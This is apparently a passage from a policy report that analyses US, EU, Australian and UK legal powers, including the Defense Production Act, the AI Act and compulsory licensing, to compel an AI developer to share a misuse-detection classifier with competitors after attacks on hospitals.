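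Since 1918, the rule has also covered contractors and other companies that act for the government with its authorization or consent. The Navy asked Congress for this change so that patent claims would not unduly restrict the department's "vital activities". KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* reproduces part of the request.

Birch would have to show that it was acting for the government, but when it screens its own customers, it is mainly looking after its own business. The government could contract with Birch and Cole to look for attacks on federal networks or veterans' hospitals, and give its consent in writing. *Advanced Software Design v Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis* (2009) is a helpful precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court held that reserve banks were acting for the government when they used an allegedly patented method to detect fraudulent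 Treasury checks. Private hospitals are further from the government's own interests than Treasury checks are, so the argument for screening on their behalf would be harder to win.

Section 1498 covers copyright, but the EU licence does not. The law firm Wiley explains in *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors Part 2* that an authorized contractor is protected from a direct infringement suit in the district court, and the copyright owner has to seek damages from the government. If Birch already had a copy of Arden's integration code, the government could therefore authorize Birch to run it.

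But Birch has no copy, and section 1498 doesn't oblige Arden to supply one. The section doesn't mention trade secrets either. If a former Arden engineer had passed the code to Birch, Arden would have to bring its copyright claim against the government but could still sue Birch over the stolen secret. Section 1498 also excludes claims that arise abroad, so it wouldn't help with Birch's servers in Ireland.

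The second American power, march-in, is narrower. Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights*, section 203 of title 35, a federal agency that paid for research can require the owner of a resulting invention to license it to others, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. The section covers inventions to which a small business or a nonprofit organization, such as a university, has taken title. One of its four grounds is that action is necessary "to alleviate health or safety needs" that the owner and its licensees aren't reasonably meeting, and attacks on hospitals might well satisfy it. The owner has sixty days to appeal, but the agency doesn't have to wait for the appeal to finish when it acts on health or safety grounds, as it does on two of the other grounds.

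*Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that no agency has ever used this power, which on paper is a quick route to a licence. GAO counted about a dozen requests since 1980, most of them over the prices of drugs and other medical technologies, and agencies refused them all. No court has interpreted the power, and GAO calls the process "arduous". The health department cited the length of the proceedings as one reason for refusing a request over the cancer drug Xtandi in 2023.

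The Commerce Department threatened to break with this record in August 2025. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused Harvard University of breaching its obligations on federally funded research and announced a comprehensive review. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the alleged failures included disclosing inventions late and doing too little to put them to practical use. GAO wrote in February 2026 that no agency had exercised the power, so the threat had not produced a licence by then. The threat came during a wider dispute between the administration and the university, which gives owners some reason to worry about the motives behind such licences.

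March-in would rarely apply to Arden. The power might cover a probe design that a university had developed with federal funding and licensed to Arden, but not work that Arden's own staff had done with investors' money. GAO found computer technology in 13,720 of the 129,643 patents that disclosed federal support and had application dates from 2000 to 2024, so some relevant patents may exist. But a product often combines federally funded patents with others, and the agency can march in only on the federally funded ones. GAO also cites an estimate that only half of the firms that do research patent their innovations. Some avoid patenting their most important innovations because patents expire.

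The government may also hold its own licence to use a federally funded invention, but its suppliers can't always rely on that licence. Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports that the vaccine maker Moderna failed to escape a patent suit by Northwestern University. Moderna had pointed to the university's licensing agreement with the federal government, Moderna's customer. If Birch wanted to rely on a federal licence to Arden's technology, it would need to check whom the licence covered.

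### Covid-19 and the missing know-how

The Covid-19 pandemic provides the best evidence of what happens when patent barriers are removed but know-how is not shared. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend its rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information for products used to prevent, contain or treat the disease. Under a revised proposal in May 2021, the suspension would last at least three years.

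The proposal was much broader than Article 31 because it included trade secrets. Adopted in full, it would have released governments from their treaty duty to protect those secrets, but it would not have forced any company to teach its process to a rival. A government that wanted the production records of an mRNA vaccine would still have needed a domestic law to demand them and authority over a company that had them. Most of those companies were in the United States and Europe.

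The decision that WTO members adopted in June 2022 was far narrower. For five years, it let developing countries authorize the production of Covid-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent and without first seeking a voluntary licence. Article 31 already allowed most of this in an emergency. The decision mainly added that a country could export any share of the vaccines it made. Its only provision on secret information clarified that protecting test data need not delay a vaccine's approval. Members postponed a decision on tests and treatments, and never agreed on one. No country is known to have made vaccines under the 2022 decision.

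Brazil came closer to a duty to share know-how. In 2021 its Congress passed a bill on compulsory licences in health emergencies, with clauses requiring patent owners to supply the information and biological material needed to reproduce a licensed invention. President Jair Bolsonaro signed the bill that September as Law 14.200, but vetoed those clauses. His government argued that they would be hard to implement and could discourage investment. In 2007 Brazil had issued a compulsory licence for Merck's HIV drug efavirenz that covered only the patent. It imported generic versions from India while its state laboratory worked out how to make the drug, which took until 2009.

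In June 2021, the World Health Organization announced a hub in South Africa to teach manufacturers in poorer countries how to make mRNA vaccines. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-related patents during the pandemic, but it declined to share its process with the hub. Afrigen, the Cape Town company at the centre of the project, worked from public information about Moderna's vaccine with help from university scientists. It announced its first laboratory-scale batches in February 2022. The hub still had no approved vaccine when the World Health Organization declared the Covid emergency over in May 2023.

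Work could go much faster when the vaccine's owner cooperated. AstraZeneca agreed in June 2020 to license its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India and transferred the process, and India authorized the resulting product in January 2021. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Serum Institute was already among the world's largest vaccine makers, its product used a different technology, and Afrigen was a small firm working while demand for Covid vaccines fell. Missing know-how was therefore only one cause of the hub's slow progress, but Afrigen's staff did have to work out for themselves things that Moderna's engineers could have told them.

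Patent licences can be enough when outsiders already know how to make the product. In March 2020, Israel authorized imports of a generic version of Kaletra, an HIV drug that doctors hoped would treat Covid-19. Generic manufacturers were already producing it, so nobody needed the patent owner's help. The licence gave Israel legal access to the generic, though the drug turned out not to work against Covid-19.

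Arden's classifier is closer to the vaccine than to the pill, but it would be easier to transfer. Much of a vaccine maker's know-how is in the skill of its staff and the details of its equipment, and passing it on takes months. Most of what Birch needs is in files, which Arden could send in an afternoon. A duty to share secrets could therefore work much faster for software than it would have for vaccines. It would also be harder to limit, since anyone who receives the files can pass them on just as easily.

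### Whether a licence should reach secrets

Drug companies had serious reasons for wanting to keep trade secrets out of the Covid measures. When a patent licence ends, the owner regains its exclusive right, but a competitor that has learned a trade secret still knows it. The know-how was also useful beyond the emergency, because the methods behind an mRNA Covid vaccine could be used against influenza or cancer. Companies warned that they would invest less in future emergencies if governments could take such knowledge, and that teaching rivals would take their few experienced engineers away from making vaccines. They preferred voluntary partnerships, in which they could choose capable recipients.

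Supporters of a broader waiver replied that a licence without know-how was often useless. Because the US government had paid for much of Moderna's vaccine development, they thought the public was owed more than what the patents disclosed. They also pointed out that manufacturing secrets could be shared without being made public. Drug companies already give them to regulators, and an order could limit access to named staff, restrict use to a single purpose and require payment. They objected that voluntary partnerships let the owner decide which countries got vaccines first.

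The investment argument is weaker for detection tools than for vaccines. Moderna developed its vaccine to sell it, whereas Arden needs a working detector to protect its own service, even if it never earns money from licensing. The threat of an order might still affect what Arden does, for instance by leading it to keep fewer labelled examples or to build its detector so tightly into its own model that nobody else could use it. The public-funding argument is also weaker, unless the state paid for Arden's research. Secrecy also matters to Arden in a way it did not for Moderna, because the hospital attackers could study a leaked classifier and change their behaviour, which a virus can't do with a leaked vaccine recipe.

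In 2025, EU legislators left trade secrets out of their compulsory licensing regulation despite the experience of Covid. To cover Arden's classifier, a legislature would have to add a separate duty to hand over specified files or to run the tool for others. It would also need a penalty for a source developer that refused, since under the EU regulation Arden could decline to explain anything without being fined.

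## The US Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the US government can compel a company to supply something, with criminal penalties for refusing. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that military orders for metals and machinery would come ahead of civilian ones. No administration is known to have used it to make one AI developer help another. But in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic over the terms on which the company supplied Claude, and most of the legal arguments about that threat also apply to Arden.

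### The powers and the grounds for refusal

Title I of the Act gives the President three powers over companies, set out in section 4511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*. The priority power lets him require companies to perform contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. Officials call a purchase with this status a rated order. Because a company could otherwise avoid this requirement by declining the work, the President may also "require acceptance and performance" of such orders by anyone he finds capable of carrying them out. Finally, he may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate.

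The priority power doesn't cover employment contracts, so officials couldn't use it to hire Arden's engineers directly. They could still order Arden to do work that only those engineers know how to do.

Agencies use the priority power routinely. They use it for software and IT services as well as weapons, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The other two powers are largely untested. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, found that presidents had barely used it between those two emergencies.

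The Act uses "national defense" much more broadly than ordinary speech does. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the current definition, which includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Federal policy counts health care as critical infrastructure, so stopping the hospital attacks would almost certainly qualify, and the President wouldn't have to declare an emergency first. Stopping a telephone fraud ring would be harder to fit under the definition.

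The Commerce Department's regulations give suppliers some grounds for refusing a rated order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), the department's office for these rules, lists them in section 700.13(c) of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Four could matter to Arden:

- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed".
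- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold, whichever is greater.
- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) doesn't allow this ground against the US government, only against private buyers.

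The Commerce Department can override these default rules. The list in FEMA's (the federal disaster agency's) copy of the regulation begins "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If the department removes a ground for refusing a particular order, the supplier has to argue that the statute doesn't authorize the order. Willfully disobeying a valid order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

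### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Anthropic sold the military a version of Claude called Claude Gov. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, Anthropic can monitor the commercial Claude in real time and intervene when it detects harmful activity. Claude Gov also records risks, but Anthropic can't see the records or intervene. The main safeguards were therefore the model's training and the contract, which barred the use of Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

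The Pentagon originally agreed to these restrictions. Starting in fall 2025, it pressed Anthropic to replace them with permission for "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add similar language to all of its AI contracts within 180 days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that AI could assemble unprecedented amounts of information about Americans, and that Claude Gov wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

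Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until that Friday to accept. According to Mondaq, Hegseth raised no concern that Claude Gov was insecure or open to compromise. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from government business, and might also use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude Gov without restriction. Rozenshtein points out that these threats conflict, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second implied that its technology was too important for the government to do without.

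Amodei publicly refused. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed the department to make the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. No DPA order is known to have followed.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that the ban wasn't justified under a statute concerned with adversaries who might sabotage government systems. She permanently blocked the measures before her, but *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

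On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, which covers a wider range of risks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work. On this reading, the government didn't need to show a bad motive. The court also rejected the retaliation claim. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

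Both rulings stood in late September. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin's order still blocked the wider campaign. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

Neither court decided what the DPA allows. The Washington ruling gives the government another way to pressure a supplier, but it would be awkward to use against Arden because the judges were concerned with software inside the Pentagon's own systems. Arden's refusal to give Birch a classifier wouldn't make Arden's product riskier for the Pentagon to use.

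### Existing products and new ones

Rozenshtein argues that the legality of a demand under Title I depends largely on whether the government wants an existing product on new terms or a product the company doesn't make. The government has a strong legal case when it asks for quicker delivery of something already on sale. Whether it can compel a company to supply something new is disputed.

FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broad view that the Act lets the government make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily produce. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had wanted the Act to go that far, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation allows companies to refuse an order for an "item not supplied", which supports Baker. But it also allows the department to lift that ground for refusal, which suggests that the officials who wrote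 it believed the Act reached further. A court might give their belief little weight, because officials can't enlarge a statute by regulation.

If the Pentagon wanted only the contractual restrictions on Claude removed, it could argue that the product was unchanged because the weights and capabilities would be the same. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service it sold and that no customer could buy Claude without them. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

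An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, and retraining a model could count as development. The Washington ruling concerned another statute, but it might help Anthropic because the judges relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. That makes it easier to argue that a Claude without them is a different product.

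### Four demands on Arden

The table applies Rozenshtein's distinction to four orders the government might give Arden. The assessments are inferences because no court has ruled on such an order.

| Demand | Existing or new | Arden's main ground for refusal | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access that Arden already sells | Existing | The buyer won't accept its regular terms | Arden must comply |
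| Hosted access that it has never offered | An existing tool, but a new service | It doesn't perform the service for others | Uncertain |
| A copy of its internal classifier | An existing tool that has never been for sale | It made the tool only for its own use | Uncertain, leaning towards Arden |
| A version adapted to Birch's model | New | The product doesn't exist | Arden probably wins |

Suppose Arden sells banks a service that screens messages for signs of intrusion. A rated order could put Birch's messages ahead of the banks'. If Arden can screen 10 million messages a day and its customers already use all of that capacity, screening 5 million for Birch would mean that 5 million of theirs had to wait or go unscreened. Arden's standard contract might also exclude AI developers. The government would then be asking for an existing service with a contractual restriction removed, as it did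 with Claude. The government's case would be stronger than it was against Anthropic, because adding a customer doesn't change what the service does.

If Arden has never sold screening, the government could still argue that its servers already do this work every day and that only the customer would be new. Arden would answer that it screens only for itself. It would also have to build an interface, check the verdicts and run Birch's traffic through its own model to operate the probe. But if a bank had paid Arden to screen 10 million messages in a trial last year, then under the two-year rule Arden could no longer refuse on the ground that the tool was only for its own use, and it would have to accept rated orders for at least that many messages. Birch, with 5 million messages a day, would use them up in two days.

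An order for a copy of Arden's classifier raises a harder question about what counts as a product. The classifier already exists and takes minutes to copy, so the government could argue that it isn't asking Arden to produce anything. The Act's definition of "materials" also includes technical information ancillary to using a product, which could cover documentation and settings. But Arden has never put the classifier on the market. A company that fills a rated order for steel gives up one batch and keeps its mill, whereas Arden would give up something closer to the mill, since Birch could run the copy indefinitely. The Commerce Department could lift the own-use exemption, but a court would then have to decide whether the statute lets the government turn a private tool into a product.

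A copy of the probe would also be incomplete, because the probe works only with Arden's model. Someone would have to retrain it for Birch's model, and the resulting detector would count as new under Rozenshtein's argument. The government could avoid this by ordering Arden to hand over the labelled examples, which already exist, and leaving Birch's engineers to build the probe. Arden could still object that it had never supplied the data to anyone, but it could no longer argue that the government was making it invent something.

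### Whether the benefit can go to competitors

Even if the Act covers Arden's tool, the government has to show that it can direct the benefit to private companies. Title I doesn't limit rated orders to government purchases. Defense contractors routinely place them with their own suppliers, and the Act has also helped a private company that mainly served civilians. In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, the Clinton administration relied partly on the Act to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility so short of money that the suppliers feared it wouldn't pay. The Bush administration briefly continued the orders. That precedent helps Birch, though the suppliers already sold gas to utilities and the utility wasn't their rival.

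The regulations allow Arden to refuse a private buyer that performs the ordered service itself, which is an obstacle for Birch because it already screens its own traffic. Birch would argue that its service is different because its classifier misses the hospital attackers, but it would be admitting this while hospitals may be preparing to sue it.

The government could avoid the dispute by placing the order itself. It could buy screening from Arden under an approved program for protecting critical infrastructure, and name Birch and Cole as the users. This looks like the strongest way to use the Act, because the contract would be federal and the government could describe the benefit to the two developers as a means of protecting hospitals. Arden could still argue that the arrangement was a subsidy to its competitors disguised as a defense purchase.

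Section 4511 has one limit that might help Arden if the government ordered it to share the tool with the whole industry. The President may not use these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet defense needs without disrupting the normal civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. These conditions fit a commodity like copper better than a classifier, which is scarce only because Arden keeps it secret and has no normal market to disrupt because nobody sells it. An order covering only Birch and Cole probably wouldn't count as controlling general distribution, so the President might not need to make these findings.

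The Act also has separate provisions for voluntary agreements between companies, which would let Arden, Birch and Cole cooperate without an order.

### The objections

Under the major questions doctrine, courts are reluctant to read a power of great economic or political importance into vague statutory language. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Arden would argue that a power to redistribute AI companies' private technology is too important to rest on a 1950 sentence about materials and services. The government would reply that Congress plainly meant this statute to let presidents direct private industry, and that an order to one company about one attack is minor compared with a tariff on most imports. That reply is strong for hosted access, but it weakens as the order moves away from priority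 for a service on sale, and it would be weakest for a permanent sharing scheme based on the same words.

Arden could object under the First Amendment that an order compels it to speak. Developers can argue that their choices in training a model are editorial, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions by social media platforms about what to show are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this principle extends to algorithms. Retraining Claude would have raised this problem directly, because Anthropic would have had to make a model that expressed values the company rejected.

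Arden has a weaker claim. A classifier gives Birch a score, and Arden's own service would keep answering its customers as before. The government would argue that it wants the tool for its function, regardless of any opinions built into it, and that courts allow more regulation of conduct than of speech. Arden could respond that some federal appeals courts have treated source code as protected expression. It could add that its written policy contains contestable judgments about which requests are harmful, and that it doesn't want to make those judgments for a competitor's customers. An order could reduce both problems by letting Birch set its own policy and thresholds. Arden's objection would be strongest if the government required its engineers to write new code or defend Arden's judgments to Birch's staff.

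The closest precedents are the disputes between Apple and the FBI in 2015 and 2016 over locked iPhones. In the best-known case, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on a phone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple objected on several grounds, including compelled speech, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. In a Brooklyn drug case, a different magistrate judge refused a similar request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

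The government has a good answer to both cases, which concerned the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. That law only fills gaps in procedure, whereas in the DPA Congress expressly authorized presidents to compel production. Rozenshtein agrees that this puts the government in a stronger position, but thinks courts might still refuse to make a company build something at odds with its own product. In the Brooklyn case, the phone ran an older operating system that Apple could already get past without writing new software, and Apple had often helped investigators do so. The judge still refused the order, so a court that doubts the underlying power may refuse an order even when the tool already exists.

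Arden could raise these arguments without risking prosecution. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with an order under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which a court can sometimes do within days. This would protect Arden better against an order for hosted access, which a judge can end, than against an order for files, which Birch might already have by the time the court ruled. Many disputes would never reach a judge. Baker observes that a power the government might have can give it enough leverage to get what it wants through consultation.

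### The information power

The Act's power to gather information, in Title VII, has been used more for AI. The President may obtain information from any person as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. In October 2023, President Biden used this power in an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training activities, the results of their adversarial tests, and the ownership and protection of their model weights. The following September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Republicans called the requirements "overreach", and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The statutory power remained, and a new president could issue a similar order.

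Biden's order makes it harder for Arden to argue that the Act has nothing to do with AI. But it is a limited precedent for compelled sharing, because the government asked developers for reports and did not require anyone to supply a product.

Officials could still use the power before an emergency to ask Arden, Birch and Cole which kinds of attack their tools detect, how often the tools miss known cases and which parts depend on the developer's own model. The answers would help an assessor judge whether an order could work without giving any company another's classifier.

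A determined administration might try to use the power as a sharing order by demanding the labelled data as information and then passing it to Birch. The Act normally keeps such information confidential when the company asks, but the President may disclose it if he determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. The wording of this exception could cover disclosure to Birch. A court would probably ask whether officials had really needed the data to administer the Act, and whether Congress would have put a power to transfer trade secrets inside a rule about confidentiality. An order for test results would be much safer for the government than an order for the data behind them.

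### Expiry and the proposed reform

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times since 1950, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other from October to November 2025. If the hospital attacks had happened during a lapse, the President would have had no priority or allocation power.

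After the Act lapsed in 2025, Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026. President Trump signed the resulting spending law in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities it extended. Trump invoked the Act again on October 22, using its financial incentives rather than its powers of compulsion, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still gave December 11 as the spending law's expiry date and described another temporary extension as possible.

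The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that four sections of the Act never expire. None of them would let the government compel Arden to do anything. Section 4514 of title 50 restricts wage and price controls, section 4557 protects companies from some liability when they comply with orders, section 4558 governs voluntary agreements, and section 4565 covers the review of foreign investments.

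A bill in Congress, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers until September 30, 2031, and tie some or all of Title I to emergencies. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. The President could use the restricted powers only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster he had declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency declared by the health secretary.

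How much this would restrict the President depends on which powers the new wording covers. The Congressional Research Service reads it as a condition on any use of Title I. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds it to the subsection on controlling general distribution in the civilian market. Read literally, the emergency test would not apply to an ordinary rated order, such as one making Arden screen Birch's traffic. The bill would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

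Even the broader reading would be only a modest obstacle in Arden's case, because the President could declare a national emergency over the hospital attacks and issue the order the same day, though he would have to do so publicly.

Other changes would affect Arden more directly. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 4511(a), so an order would have to be necessary for national defense. It would raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000, still a small sum for a large AI company. It would also prohibit the President from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal information, which could include much of the data behind Arden's account-linking system.

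One provision would let the President waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. If a misuse-detection tool qualified as a critical technology, he could remove Arden's grounds for refusal himself.

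## Other legal powers to demand a tool, information or help

Outside the United States, governments have many ways to make a technology company cooperate, but most of them would bring Birch nothing. They give officials information or oblige the company to act itself. Competition law is the established exception, because the European Commission has used it to make a dominant company disclose secrets to its rivals. (Some sectors have narrower schemes, such as those for sharing chemical safety data.)

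The table compares the main powers in the EU, Australia and the United Kingdom. Only the AI Act names AI developers as its targets. For the other laws, the entries on AI developers and competitors are inferences, because no known case has applied those laws to a misuse-detection tool.

| Power | Trigger | Who must respond | What the state can demand | Can it go to a competitor? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
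| EU emergency regulation: information request | Emergency mode, and a severe or imminent shortage | Suppliers of listed goods or services; an AI developer only if the list includes detection | Capacity, stocks, planned output, supply problems | No | None for refusing |
| EU emergency regulation: priority-rated request | Emergency mode, and a severe and persistent shortage of listed goods | Firms established in the EU, if they agree | Goods | Yes | Up to €100,000 for breaking an accepted request |
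| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | A compliance check or a systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Documents, information, access to the model | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 93 | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | The same providers | Changes to the provider's own model, or its withdrawal | Only if the provider offers | The same |
| Australia: critical infrastructure directions | A serious incident affecting critical infrastructure | Its owners, operators and managed service providers; rarely an AI developer | Information or specified actions | No express provision | Civil penalty, or up to two years' prison for defying an order to act |
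| Australia: technical assistance and capability notices | Serious crime or national security | Communications providers, probably including AI developers | Technical information and help for an agency | No | About A$10 million at 2018 values |
| UK: technical capability notice | The need to carry out surveillance warrants | Telecommunications operators, arguably including AI developers | The ability to supply communications and data | No | Court order |
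| UK: national security notice | National security | Telecommunications operators in the UK | Specified steps, including services | Unclear | Court order |
| EU competition law | Abuse of a dominant position | The dominant company | Supply, a licence or disclosure | Yes | Up to 10% of turnover |

### Information for officials

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act provides powers over information and supplies, and activating its emergency mode can also make the EU's crisis compulsory licence available. The preamble to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747* (2024), gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example of a crisis. This strengthens the case for using the Act in response to the hospital attacks, but they would still have to severely disrupt free movement or supply chains.

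If the Council activated the emergency mode and listed misuse detection as a crisis-relevant service, the Commission would first have to ask Arden to provide information voluntarily. If Arden didn't answer or its answer was inadequate, the Commission could make a formal request, but only about production capacity and stocks of goods, expected output of goods over the next three months, and disruptions or shortages in the supply of goods or services. Officials could therefore ask whether detection services were running short, but not how Arden's classifier works. Arden would have up to 20 working days to reply, and it could refuse, with reasons, if replying might significantly disrupt its operations. The Commission couldn't share the reply in a way that revealed Arden's trade secrets.

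The Commission has much stronger powers under the AI Act, and they don't depend on an emergency. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers over providers of general-purpose models, which are designed to escalate. The European Commission's *Article 91* first lets officials request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information they need to check its compliance. If that information is insufficient, or they want to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* then lets them evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 covers corrective measures.

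These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Before then, the Commission had to rely on companies to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to access to its Mythos model. The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release, topics closely related to misuse detection. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests.

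Press accounts differ on how many companies faced questions about safety. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) links the requests sent to more than 30 companies with the summer's security incidents, but Mondaq says the requests to that larger group concerned training data and copyright.

For an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and anything that the provider's own employees can use. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that the provider could use to follow the evaluators' work. Arden might object that its classifier is separate software and that Article 92 mentions access only to the "general-purpose AI model". But Arden relies on the classifier to control the model's risks, and evaluators could hardly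 judge those risks without seeing the classifier operate.

Even if officials had complete access, Birch would still have no detector to run on its own traffic. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary for their tasks and must delete it once they no longer need it.

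Article 78 still lets the authorities exchange information with one another and issue warnings. The Commission could probably use this to alert Birch to the attackers' methods, but handing over Arden's classifier as a "warning" would defeat the confidentiality rule. The article also refers to exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, one of which protects people who disclose a secret to defend a legitimate interest that the law recognises. A government lawyer might cite that exception, but it is a defence for someone accused of misusing a secret and doesn't give officials the power to order a transfer.

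In one situation, people working for Birch could read Arden's secrets. If the Commission was proposing to fine Birch and had documents from Arden on its file, it could let a small number of named outside lawyers and technical experts see them unredacted. They couldn't show the documents to Birch or use them for anything except the case and related proceedings, so they could use them to defend Birch against the fine but not to help it catch the attackers. If one of them took a job at Birch or another company in the same market during the investigation or within three years of its end, the Commission would have to be told promptly.

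### Action by Arden itself

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch. The measures the Commission can request concern the provider's own model. Arden has already banned the hospital attackers, so the Commission would have little to ask of it beyond keeping them out.

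Birch and Cole are more likely targets, because the Commission could tell them to improve their detection. The implementing regulation also allows interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and Birch appears to have broken the Act. Blocking Birch's model might stop the attackers sooner than transferring Arden's tool would, but it would also cut off hospitals and other honest customers that depend on it.

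Under Article 93, a provider discussing a systemic risk with the AI Office can offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission can make them binding. If Arden offered to screen other developers' traffic, officials could hold it to that promise. The drafters probably had in mind commitments about the provider's own model, though the wording doesn't expressly limit them to that.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 seems better suited to the attacks, because it covers major hospitals and lets the government intervene during a serious cyber incident. The Home Affairs minister must be satisfied, among other things, that the incident seriously threatens Australia's stability, defence or national security and that no existing regulatory system would provide a practical and effective response. The minister can then authorise three kinds of measure for up to 20 days at a time:

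- **Information directions** require a company to provide information about the incident.
- **Action directions** require it to do, or stop doing, something specified. The minister must first find that it is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself.
- **Intervention requests** allow the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to work on the affected computers. The prime minister and the defence minister must agree, and a direction to the company must be unlikely to work.

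These measures only reach companies with a formal connection to the affected infrastructure. The government could direct the hospital, its owner or a company that manages its computer systems, but it couldn't direct Arden merely because Arden knows how to recognise the attackers. If Arden managed the hospital's security, an action direction might require it to run its classifier on the hospital's systems. The Act could also cover a developer directly if it processed critical data for hospitals or government, depending on its contracts. Even then, the Act doesn't expressly provide for giving the classifier to a competitor of the company that holds it.

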